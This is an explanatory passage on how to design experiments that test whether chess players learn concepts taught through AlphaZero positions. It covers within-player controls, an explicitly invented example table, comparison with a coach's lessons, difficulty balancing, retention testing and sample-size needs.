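A larger study could use each player as their own control. Suppose each player gets eight concepts, and a program randomly chooses four to teach. The players first solve puzzles for all eight, then study prototypes for the four chosen concepts with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solve new puzzles for all eight. If studying AlphaZero's moves just encourages players to look for unusual ideas, their scores should rise about equally on taught and untaught concepts. The figures below are invented.

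| Concepts | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 25% | 47% | 22 |
| Untaught | 25% | 40% | 15 |

In this case, the teaching added only 7 points, but without the second row the gain would appear to be 22. If learning one concept helps with another, the difference will underestimate the benefit of the teaching, so the eight concepts should be as distinct as possible.

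This comparison shows whether players learned something specific to the taught concepts, but not whether choosing lessons with concept vectors works better than existing methods. To test that, a coach would select AlphaZero positions of similar difficulty, and a second group would study them for the same amount of time. Both groups would then take the same test, with puzzles on the concepts and puzzles from ordinary games. If the second group did as well as the first, the vectors would have added nothing for a player who has a good coach.

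To control for differences in puzzle difficulty, half of the players could receive a given puzzle before the lessons and the other half afterwards, so that hard puzzles affect both scores equally. An independent chess program could score each answer by how much it reduces the player's chances of winning. Suppose AlphaZero's move gives a 62% chance and the grandmaster's gives 61%. The original scoring counts the grandmaster's move as a failure, but this one would deduct only one percentage point, which reflects the move's quality much better. The researchers could still report agreement with AlphaZero separately.

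Measuring retention requires another test a month or more after the lessons, with new puzzles and no reminder of the concepts. The chess-club experiment shows why researchers should test people without assistance. Delaying the test would also show whether the players had learned an idea or only remembered the style of the recent answers. Checking whether players use the ideas in their own games would be even better, though suitable positions might come up too rarely to measure this.

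Some studies of AI assistance use a within-subjects design, in which every participant experiences each kind of help. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes one with 20 chess players who received different kinds of advice during play. This design works well for assistance because the advice stops when the condition ends. It is harder to use for learning because players can't unlearn a concept before the next condition, which is why each player in the design above is taught some concepts and not others.

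The main obstacle is recruiting enough participants. Suppose the lessons raise scores on new puzzles to 47%, while the control lessons raise them to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold, a study needs about 260 independent answers in each condition, roughly five times as many as each phase of the grandmaster study had. Answers from the same player tend to be alike, so a real study would need more than 260.

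Weaker players are much easier to recruit, and a study with several hundred of them could show whether prototypes are a good way to teach. But they would be learning ideas that grandmasters already know, so their progress wouldn't show that AlphaZero had taught people anything new. A sensible compromise would be to work out the teaching method with club players, then use grandmasters' limited time to test the concepts that seem most likely to be new.
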